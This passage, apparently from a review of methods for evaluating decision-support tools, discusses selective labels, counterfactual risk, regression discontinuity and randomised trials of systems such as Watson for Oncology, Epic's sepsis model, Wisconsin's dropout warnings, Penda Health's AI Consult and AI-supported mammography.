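Some of the remaining gap may reflect local practice. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, trained Watson, while Korean doctors follow different guidelines and their patients have different insurance cover. Agreement can also differ between hospitals in the same country. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* found 91% agreement on colorectal cancer at a hospital in Shanghai, while *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found 66.9% at another Chinese hospital.

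None of these figures measures whether Watson was right. Suppose each of 100 patients has one best treatment, and the board chooses it for 80. If Watson agrees with the board in 96 cases, it must have chosen the best treatment for between 76 and 84 patients. If it agrees in only 49, the number could be anywhere from 29 to 69. High agreement therefore means that the system is about as good as the board, however good that is, and can improve little on the board's decisions. Low agreement leaves the system's accuracy much less certain, which is a reason to check whose choices were right.

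The board's own opinion can also change. IBM reported that Watson agreed with 73% of the Manipal board's original decisions about breast cancer patients, and with 90% after the board reviewed the old cases again in light of current evidence. In the Korean study, agreement fell to about 20% for patients aged 70 and over. The board there may have had good reasons to treat older patients differently, or it may have been undertreating them. To find out, independent experts could review the disputed cases without knowing which recommendation came from Watson, but even they could not be sure how a patient would have responded to the other treatment.

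### Accurate but too late

An accurate sepsis alert is useful only if it comes before staff would have acted anyway. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians, who read accounts of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they suggested starting antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the definition that Epic used to train the second version of its sepsis model. At Emory and MetroHealth, the typical correct alert came less than five hours before the patient met that definition. Clinicians may spot sepsis more easily in a written case than on a busy ward, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that a model can predict its label well and still alert staff after the best time to start treatment.

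An early alert may also have no effect. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when their hospital used the first version of Epic's model. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's model improved patients' outcomes. It compared deaths before and after a hospital switched on the alerts, so the alerts may not have caused the improvement. The tests of the second version did not measure its effect on patients' health.

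Even when an alert comes before a clinician's order, the measured warning time may be too optimistic. A doctor may already be worried about a patient but want to examine them again before ordering anything. Hospital records include the time of the order but often not the time the doctor first became concerned, so researchers cannot tell how many "early" alerts came before that concern.

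## Past records: missing outcomes and natural experiments

Hospitals usually find out eventually which of their patients had sepsis. Court records have a larger gap, because courts can't observe how the defendants they jailed would have behaved if released. Outcome data that exists only for some decisions, such as release, is called selectively labeled.

Suppose that 1,000 defendants come before a court. The judges release 700 of them, and the police re-arrest 70 of those before trial, a rate of 10%. If the judges had released everyone, the rate would have been:

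overall rate = (70 + re-arrests among the 300 jailed defendants) / 1,000

The re-arrest rate is 7% if the police would have re-arrested none of the 300 jailed defendants if released, and 37% if they would have re-arrested all of them. The records are consistent with any rate in between. The width of this range, 30 percentage points, equals the share of defendants in jail, so adding more records would not narrow it if that share stayed the same.

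The range is even wider for the people a tool flags. Suppose a tool rates 200 of the 1,000 defendants as high risk. The judges release only 80 of these, and the police re-arrest 20. The flag is correct for 25% of those released, but it could be correct for anywhere from 10% to 70% of all 200. Of the 800 unflagged defendants, the judges release 620 and the police re-arrest 50, so the re-arrest rate for all 800 could be anywhere from 6% to 29%. Because the two ranges overlap, the records alone don't show that flagged defendants are riskier than the others. Judges tend to jail the people they consider most dangerous, so outcomes are most often missing for the group in which it is most important to test the tool.

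### Narrowing the range

Narrowing the range requires assumptions about the missing outcomes. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) brings the common assumptions into one framework.

The most convenient assumption is that there are no unmeasured causes, meaning that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. For example, if the court records only whether each defendant has a previous conviction, the assumption implies that jailed defendants with a previous conviction would have behaved like released defendants with one, and the same holds for defendants without one.

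| | Defendants | Released | Re-arrested | Rate among released | Expected re-arrests among the jailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conviction | 600 | 500 | 30 | 6% | 6 |
| Previous conviction | 400 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 40 |

Adding the 46 expected re-arrests to the 70 known ones gives an overall rate of 11.6%. This is higher than the 10% rate among released defendants because judges were more likely to jail people with convictions. But judges may also have noticed things that the records omit, such as a relative in court offering a defendant a place to stay, or a defendant making threats. If judges use this information well, the jailed defendants are riskier than their records suggest, and 11.6% is too low.

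An analyst who doubts the assumption can relax it by degrees. If jailed defendants are between one and two times as likely to reoffend as released defendants with the same record, the 46 re-arrests expected among them could be as many as 92, and the overall rate lies between 11.6% and 16.2%. The multiplier is a guess, but the analyst can calculate how large it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Rambachan and colleagues did this with data from an Australian bank, whose credit score seemed more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They calculated how strong the unmeasured causes would have to be for that difference to disappear. The bank still has to judge whether causes that strong are plausible.

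Differences between judges can replace some of the guesswork. Suppose a court randomly assigns 500 cases to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 450 defendants, and the police re-arrest 55 of them. If all 500 had been released, the re-arrest rate would have been between 11% and 21%, depending on how many of the 50 detained defendants would have been re-arrested. The strict judge releases 250, and the police re-arrest 15 of them, so the same calculation gives a range of 3% to 53%. Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from chance, so the true rate must lie where the two ranges overlap, between 11% and 21%. The method fails if assignment is not random, for example if one judge gets the violent cases. It also fails if judges affect re-arrests in other ways, such as by ordering closer supervision of the people they release.

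A rejected applicant may have a credit card or a loan from another bank. Lenders can sometimes also use defaults on those debts in place of the missing outcome, provided that the defaults are as informative about rejected applicants as about accepted ones.

### Simulated gains in bail decisions

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to compare bail judges with an algorithm. In simulations, letting the algorithm choose whom to jail could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without changing the number jailed, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could shrink at the same time.

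The two invented judges show how such a comparison can avoid missing outcomes. All 450 defendants whom the lenient judge released have a recorded outcome. The algorithm can pick 200 of them to jail, leaving 250 free, as many as the strict judge released. If the police re-arrested ten of those 250, the algorithm would have done better than the strict judge, whose released defendants had 15 re-arrests.

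A researcher can use past records to simulate jailing a defendant whom a judge released, because a person in jail cannot miss court or commit a crime outside. But the records don't show what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Evaluating a policy that would move people both into and out of jail therefore requires assumptions about the jailed defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues tested how much their results changed with different assumptions about how often those defendants would have failed to appear in court.

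The study is strong evidence that judges' decisions could be improved, but weaker evidence about decision support, because the algorithm makes the final decision in the simulation. In practice, judges see a score and may disregard it, so researchers have also run a randomised trial of a pretrial score.

### Testing only on approved loans

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, measured how misleading it can be to test a model only on people whose outcomes are known. They used 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank funded 44.9% of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. Without further assumptions, the default rate could have been anywhere from 0.9% to 56% if the bank had funded every application.

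Nobody knows whether the unfunded applicants would have defaulted, so the researchers simulated the outcomes. They fitted models of funding and default to part of the data, then used them to generate artificial funding decisions and defaults for all the applicants. This let them train models on the applicants who were funded in the simulation and test them on everyone.

Tests on funded applicants alone understated the gap in average predicted risk between people from disadvantaged areas and everyone else. They also overstated the AUROC of models trained only on funded loans. Models trained on both funded loans and estimated outcomes for unfunded applicants had a higher AUROC across all applicants.

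The simulation favours this remedy because its artificial defaults depend only on information in the application, while real defaults may also depend on facts the application leaves out. For example, some loans go unfunded because the applicant turned down the bank's terms, perhaps after finding a better offer or losing a job. The finding that tests on funded loans can mislead is therefore better supported than the finding that estimated outcomes can fix the problem.

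### When past help hides the risk

An agency can misjudge risk even when it knows the outcome in every case. In the earlier hotline example, past investigations made high-risk families look safe. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats this effect as a separate problem from selective labels, although one tool can have both. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, found signs of the effect in more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's hotline.

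They trained an ordinary model on all the calls to predict whether someone would report the family again within six months. They trained a counterfactual model only on the calls staff had not investigated, so it estimated the risk if the agency did nothing. To compare the two, they looked at which children the agency later removed from home, reasoning that these were generally the most serious cases.

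The ordinary model had an AUROC of 0.48 for predicting removals, slightly worse than guessing, while the counterfactual model had 0.62. If each model had selected half of all calls for investigation, about the share actually investigated, the ordinary model would have screened out nearly half of the children whom the agency later removed, compared with 27% for the counterfactual model.

A standard test favoured the wrong model. Judged against the recorded outcomes, the ordinary model looked better, because those outcomes include families whom the agency had already helped. The researchers therefore estimated what would have happened to every family without an investigation. Let m be the predicted chance of another report without an investigation, e the estimated chance that staff would investigate such a call, and Y the recorded outcome (1 for another report, 0 for none). Then:

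estimate for an investigated call = m

estimate for an uninvestigated call = m + (Y − m) / (1 − e)

If staff investigate 80% of calls of a certain kind, the method counts the prediction error for each uninvestigated call five times, once for itself and four times for similar calls that staff investigated. Statisticians call this method doubly robust because, with enough data, it gives the right average if either the model of outcomes or the model of staff decisions is correct. The counterfactual model was better by this measure.

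The method also assumes there are no unmeasured causes. The researchers consider this reasonable because the data include more than 1,000 features, among them the call workers' ratings of risk and danger. The evidence from removals is helpful, but it relies on the agency's own staff having removed the right children.

Ignoring the effect of help can also distort a fairness audit. In one of the paper's examples, a model perfectly predicts which pupils will fail an exam without tutoring. Only boys get tutoring, because the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, and every boy who gets it passes. An auditor who counts the model's warnings about those boys as false alarms will conclude that the model is unfair to boys.

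### Before and after a system arrives

Once an organisation has switched a system on, researchers can study its effect on outcomes directly, most simply by comparing the periods before and after. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Boussina and colleagues (2024) of a sepsis warning system, where such comparisons indicated that fewer patients died after the system came into use.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that deaths would not have fallen without the system. New staff, a campaign to improve sepsis care or a healthier mix of patients could reduce deaths over the same period. The alerts may also change who counts as a sepsis patient. Suppose that 120 of a hospital's 1,000 sepsis patients die (12%) in the year before the alerts. The next year, the alerts lead doctors to diagnose another 200 mild cases in patients who would have recovered anyway. If 120 patients die again, the death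 rate falls to 10% (120 of 1,200), although the alerts have saved nobody. Counting deaths among everyone who arrives with signs of infection would avoid this problem.

A comparison group helps to rule out other explanations. In 2011 Kentucky passed a law that required judges to consider a pretrial risk score. It made release without money bail the default for defendants with a low or moderate score, but not for those with a high one. Researchers can therefore calculate:

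effect of the default = change for low- and moderate-risk defendants − change for high-risk defendants

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general trend towards leniency. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful in Kentucky. The same law also reduced penalties for some drug offences and encouraged police to issue citations instead of arresting people, which may have changed who came before the judges.

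Liu and colleagues cite the economist Alex Albright's work on Kentucky as evidence that risk tools can make judges more lenient. Albright also found that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants with a moderate score than for similar white defendants. Megan Stevenson studied how statewide trends changed after the law. She found that judges set bail very differently at first but released only slightly more people. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases.

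The gains that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated therefore did not occur in Kentucky. This suggests that much of a simulated gain can disappear once judges make the final decision. It does not refute the simulation, which used a different model and assumed that courts would follow it.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Comparing people just above and just below a score's cut-off can give a closer comparison than comparing people from two different years. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) uses such a cut-off to study the state's Dropout Early Warning System, launched in 2012. The system uses more than 40 facts about pupils and their schools to estimate each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. Counsellors mainly use its risk labels to decide which new high school pupils to look at first.

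The predictions were fairly accurate. Across about 215,000 pupils the AUROC was 0.80, and the labels separated pupils with very different prospects.

| Label | Approximate share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 83% | Nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| High risk | 11% | Just under 70% |

The scores understated pupils' chances of graduating, especially for white pupils. Among pupils who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, white pupils had scores of about 0.35 and non-white pupils about 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore reach white pupils before equally at-risk non-white pupils.

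To find out whether the labels helped pupils, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares pupils just either side of a cut-off. Pupils just below the high-risk cut-off are almost identical to those just above it, except that schools are supposed to give priority to those below it. The researchers fitted a line to the graduation rates on each side and measured the gap between the two lines at the cut-off.

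The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The moderate-risk label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points compared with the low-risk label (−2.7 to 7.1). Liu and colleagues describe the effects as "weak or null", but the study is too imprecise to show that the labels had no effect. Only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the high-risk cut-off to be included, so even an estimated gain of 6 points would not have been statistically significant. A true gain of 5 points would be impressive, since graduation rates at Wisconsin schools in the 35th and 85th percentiles differ by about that much.

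The design assumes that nothing else affecting graduation changes abruptly at the cut-off. That would be false if staff could push particular pupils over the cut-off to get them extra help, which seems unlikely with a statewide model and many inputs. A greater limitation is that the result applies only to pupils near the cut-off. Those with much lower scores might gain more from the label, or less. The comparison also misses any benefit that pupils on both sides received, such as help from counsellors who noticed them because of the system.

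The researchers limited the comparison to the districts that logged in to the system at least once a year, about two-thirds of the total. Logging in does not guarantee that anyone acted on the labels, and they suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to use the labels to help students effectively.

### Pupils or schools?

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, spending and local income. They compared the 11% of pupils whom each model rated most at risk.

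| | All data | School and district data only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores, in standard deviations below average | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |

The simpler model found a group almost as likely to drop out, because Wisconsin's schools are highly segregated by income. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of all dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that working at the level of schools or districts was also "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". A state can provide smaller classes or better buildings for a struggling school, but not for a single pupil.

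School-level targeting misses struggling pupils in good schools. About 10% of pupils fell outside its high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. The researchers say that counsellors in those schools probably have more time for these pupils. They also warn against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

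Their claim that the simpler method would work just as well depends on their assumption that help adds the same number of percentage points to any pupil's chance of graduating, unless the pupil is already almost certain to graduate. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so 11% is about 7,150. If help adds 5 points, either method produces about 360 extra graduates.

Suppose instead that help prevents one in eight of the dropouts that would otherwise occur. Targeting by individual scores then produces about 350 extra graduates, and targeting by school about 290, because the group chosen by individual scores contains more future dropouts. But targeting by school could also produce more graduates. Pupils in the school-level group have better attendance and test scores, and the researchers think they may respond better to help. The Wisconsin records are not enough to determine which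 method would work better, because they show who graduated but not which kinds of help worked for whom.

### Who is at risk and who would benefit

With most risk scores, people avoid this question by assuming that those at greatest risk most need help. If help cuts every pupil's risk by the same fraction, ranking pupils by risk gives the same order as ranking them by benefit. If it cuts every pupil's risk by the same number of percentage points, the order doesn't matter, provided every pupil's risk is high enough to fall that far.

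A risk score can also be a poor guide when the pupils at highest risk benefit less from help than others do. Suppose that pupils who plan to leave school for a job have a 60% chance of dropping out, and advising reduces it to 57%. Pupils who are falling behind in maths have a 30% chance, and advising reduces it to 15%. A school with 100 advising places would prevent three dropouts by giving them all to the first group and 15 by giving them all to the second. If the school ranked pupils by a perfectly accurate risk score, it would give all the places to the first group.

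Predicting benefit is harder than predicting risk, because a model has to learn how similar people fare both with and without help. If a school has always advised its highest-risk pupils, its records contain no similar pupils who went without advice.

Risk is sometimes the right target anyway. Coston, Mishler and colleagues point out that a child-welfare agency must respond whenever it has good reason to suspect that a child is in danger, so it normally looks for the riskiest cases. It would not leave a child in serious danger because another family was likely to respond better to its services. Schools and job centres usually have more freedom to prioritise the people who would benefit most. Liu and colleagues describe a pilot in which a tool suggested the employment programme with the largest estimated effect for each jobseeker, although caseworkers largely ignored the tool.

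An organisation can start collecting the missing evidence whenever it has more eligible people than places. A school could keep some advising places for the pupils whose cases it considers most urgent and fill the rest by lottery from pupils at every level of risk. Comparing lottery winners and losers at each level would show where advising made the most difference.

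## Randomised trials in clinics

Researchers can also choose at random which staff get a decision-support system. As with randomly assigned judges, the two groups should then differ only by chance, so the group without the tool shows roughly how the other group would have done without it.

A randomised trial in a clinic measures the effect of having access to a tool, which may be smaller than the effect of using it. Researchers normally count all clinicians in the group they were assigned to, even those who ignore the tool (an intention-to-treat analysis), because keen users may be better or more careful clinicians to begin with. This analysis suits a manager deciding whether to buy a tool, who can pay for access but can't guarantee that anyone will use it.

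Drug trials usually randomise patients. This works less well for decision-support tools, because a clinician who learns something from an alert about one patient can apply it to later patients in the comparison group. Those patients then get some of the benefit, which makes the tool look less useful than it is. Researchers therefore often run a cluster-randomised trial, which randomises clinicians or whole clinics instead.

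The price is a larger trial. Patients who see the same clinician tend to have somewhat similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. If each clinician sees m patients, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two patients of the same clinician, the trial needs more patients by a factor of:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 90 patients per clinician and an intraclass correlation of only 0.0056, the design effect is 1.5. A trial that randomises clinicians and includes 9,000 patients therefore provides only as much information as one that randomises 6,000 patients individually.

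### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, provide most of the care. In early 2025 Penda introduced a new version of AI Consult, which sends the patient's record to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, as the clinical officer fills it in. A green mark means the model found no problems, and a yellow mark means it has produced advice that the clinician can open or ignore. The clinician still makes every decision, but must acknowledge a red warning to clear it from the screen.

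Penda and OpenAI jointly studied the tool's introduction. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

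| Type of error | Reduction with the tool (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| Investigations | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

These figures imply that the raters saw diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% and 49%.

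The random split and the blinded raters make this fairly strong evidence that the tool improved the notes. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, but random disagreement would tend to make a real difference look smaller rather than create a false one. Better reasons for caution are that OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The 13% reduction in treatment errors comes from the seven weeks after Penda began coaching the clinicians who had the tool and telling them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. In the first month, when clinicians had the tool but little encouragement to act on it, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could easily be due to chance. A clinic that simply switched the tool on might get a result closer to the first month's.

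Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits and got answers from about 40% of them. Of these, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

### The trial of treatment failure

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested whether patients fared better when clinicians used the tool. The trial began four days after the first study ended. It randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or specialist care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants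 phoned patients after three days and again after 14. Family physicians then judged each reported problem without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

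The raw rate was higher with the tool while the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, for example, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585.

The trial's adjusted result is a better guide than its raw rates, which are not evidence of harm. Raw rates can make a tool look harmful even when it helps at every clinic. In an invented example, treatment fails for 3% of patients at clinic A and 1% at clinic B, and a tool cuts both rates by a fifth. Clinic A has 3,000 patients with the tool and 1,000 without it, and clinic B has the reverse. Failures then total 80 among the 4,000 patients with the tool and 60 among the 4,000 without it, because most patients with the tool are at the clinic where treatment fails more often. In the real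 trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, although each was very uncertain on its own.

The notes improved again. Physicians reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the thoroughness of the record were each about 1.7 times as high when the clinician had the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in several specific decisions, such as whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly for patients with a fever. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a real change.

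### Better notes, similar outcomes

The first of the two Penda studies found a difference in how patients felt that was too small to rule out chance, and the second found better notes. These findings are compatible, but it is unclear why better notes did not lead to a clear fall in treatment failures.

Most of the errors that physicians find in notes cannot lead to treatment failure within two weeks. The first study's figures imply that the tool prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. In the trial, only about 20 patients per 1,000 had a treatment failure without the tool. Even if the tool had prevented every failure, at least 52 of those 72 errors would have made no difference to this outcome. If one error in 50 leads to a failure, preventing 72 errors prevents one or two failures.

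Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says that even meaningful improvements in reasoning may lead to only small changes in outcomes, which are very hard to measure.

The tool may have improved the notes more than the care. AI Consult warns clinicians about missing details, and the raters saw only the clinicians' notes. A clinician who had always asked about allergies, but began recording the answers only when the tool prompted it, would get a better rating without treating anyone differently. In the first study, history-taking showed the largest improvement.

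Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested how far ratings of notes can be trusted in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* Health workers at two clinics in Nigeria wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician separately examined and treated each patient, then assessed both plans. For 491 of the patients, the physician did not know which plan had been revised.

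The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half the patients and liked the feedback. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The health workers also dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative, but added tests for anaemia and urinary infections that came back negative. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

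That study shows that reviewers can prefer a plan that is no better for the patient. It does not prove that Penda's gains were limited to the notes, because it used a different tool and the revised plans never affected anyone's treatment. But both Penda studies judged quality from notes, so their quality ratings are weaker evidence about care than they first appear.

The trial's short follow-up could also have missed some benefit, as untreated high blood pressure rarely causes a crisis within 14 days. But the tool did not appear to help clinicians find more cases. They newly diagnosed it in 4.7% of adults with the tool and 5.5% without it, a difference that chance could explain.

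Some of the benefit may have reached the comparison group. Clinicians from both groups worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases. Some in the comparison group may also have used AI Consult in the first study, only days earlier. During that study, the share of visits that started with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests they were learning from it. They would have kept that knowledge after losing access.

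### What the trial could have missed

The power of a trial is its chance of producing a statistically significant result if the tool has an effect of a given size. Agweyu and colleagues planned for 80% power to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. A reduction that large would have been remarkable, given that the tool reduced treatment errors by 13% in the earlier study.

If p is the failure rate without the tool and q the rate with it, the standard formula for 80% power is roughly:

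patients per group = design effect × 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The squared difference at the bottom makes small effects very expensive to detect. With p at 2% and the design effect of 1.5 that the researchers assumed, the formula gives these totals for both groups together, before allowing for patients who drop out:

| Failure rate with the tool | Relative reduction | Patients needed |
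|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 50% | 7,000 |
| 1.5% | 25% | 32,000 |
| 1.74% | 13% | 128,000 |

If failures had fallen by the same proportion as treatment errors, the trial would have needed about 14 times as many patients to detect the change, with about 1,400 clinicians seeing 90 patients each. Running it longer at Penda would not have been enough, because the trial had only about 100 clinicians and the design effect grows as each sees more patients. Under the researchers' assumptions, no number of patients seen by those clinicians would give the trial 80% power for an effect that small. The researchers considered extending the trial to study hospital admissions and deaths, which are even rarer, but decided against it after simulations suggested they might need more than 100,000 patients.

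The confidence interval is more informative than the lack of statistical significance. The trial's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the data were compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year. If they all resembled those in the trial, the estimate would mean 2,000 fewer failures a year, with a range from 5,200 fewer to 400 more. GPT-4o cost about four cents per patient, so at the best estimate, each failure avoided would cost $8 in model fees, excluding staff time and software. A clinic manager could reasonably keep the tool given these estimates, particularly since antibiotic spending was also about 15 cents lower per patient. But that saving came from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance.

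The abstract states that the tool "was safe but did not reduce treatment failure". Both claims are a little too strong. The trial did not establish whether the tool reduced failures. The 31 deaths and hospital admissions across both groups are also too few to rule out a rare harm, as the researchers acknowledge later in the paper.

These results apply to GPT-4o, which Penda had chosen partly because it responded quickly. Much stronger models have since come out. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) note in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that evaluators can fix the model version so that updates do not change what they are testing. But that version may be out of date by the time the results appear. In this trial, they appeared 11 months after the last patient enrolled.

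A better model would not necessarily have changed the outcome, because more accurate warnings would help little if clinicians responded to them in the same way. Physicians reviewed 1,000 of GPT-4o's red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 20% of the warnings and partly followed another 57%, and the physicians thought most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. A stronger model might still catch problems that GPT-4o missed, which a review of GPT-4o's warnings cannot reveal.

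### Breast screening in Sweden

In cancer screening, researchers can get closer to the real goal within a few years. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas. Because the software sorted each mammogram separately, the researchers could randomise women instead of radiologists.

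*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported on detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

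| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The saving in labour is valuable regardless of later patient outcomes.

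The evidence on interval cancers is less decisive. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin, here 20%. AI support met that standard, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers. For a screening programme short of radiologists, a method that is at most slightly worse and needs far fewer readings may be good enough.

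Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, there would have been about 33 fewer. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them exposed women to unnecessary treatment. Twenty-three of the 76 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, although about half of those were high-grade.

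The higher sensitivity does not settle this, because every cancer found at screening counts as a success, including any that were harmless. If AI support had found the same 338 cancers without preventing any interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. Following the women through later screenings would help, since earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find in the AI group. Deaths from breast cancer would be the most direct measure, but studying them would take many more years.

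### Faster X-rays and smarter stethoscopes

A tool can also do its own job well without improving later steps in care. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, by Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, describes the LungIMPACT trial, which tested software that moved abnormal chest X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue at five English hospital trusts. The median time to report an X-ray fell from 47 hours to 34, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. But patients with lung cancer did not get a diagnosis or start treatment any sooner, and their cancers were at a similar stage.

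This is unsurprising, because the median time from X-ray to diagnosis was 44 days in the AI group. A saving of 13 hours is only about 1% of that wait, even if later delays don't cancel any of it. The trial left the rest of the process unchanged. Hospitals that want faster diagnoses would probably gain more from shortening the later waits, which might also make the software more useful.

Another British trial tested a stethoscope that uses AI to detect signs of heart disease. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomised 205 general practices to receive the stethoscopes or continue as usual. After a year, the practices with stethoscopes had not diagnosed more heart failure than the others. Their rate was 6% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% lower to 2% higher.

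Doctors carried out only 12,725 examinations with the stethoscope in practices with 701,933 registered patients, and some practices used it less over time. Because doctors examined fewer than 2% of their patients with it, even an excellent device might have had little effect on the total. The trial therefore provides clear evidence about supplying practices with stethoscopes in this way, but much less clear evidence about the stethoscope itself.

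Imperial College London, which led the trial, gives a more positive account of the device. Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, reports that patients examined with it were nearly twice as likely to get a new diagnosis of heart failure as those who were not. But doctors chose which patients to examine with it, presumably those who were breathless or had other symptoms, and statistical adjustment may not remove that difference. A trial of the device itself could enrol patients with such symptoms and randomise whether each patient's doctor sees the AI's result.

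## Randomised trials in courts and public services

Randomised trials of decision-support systems are rarer in courts and public services than in clinics. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe is the first real-world trial of how a risk score affects judges' decisions in criminal cases.

### Bail decisions in Dane County

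The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest there, a court commissioner (a type of judge) decides at a first hearing whether to release the arrested person on a signature bond (a promise to return to court) or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses a person's age, current charge and criminal record to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for re-arrest. It also flags people with a raised risk of re-arrest for a violent crime. A local formula turns these results into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

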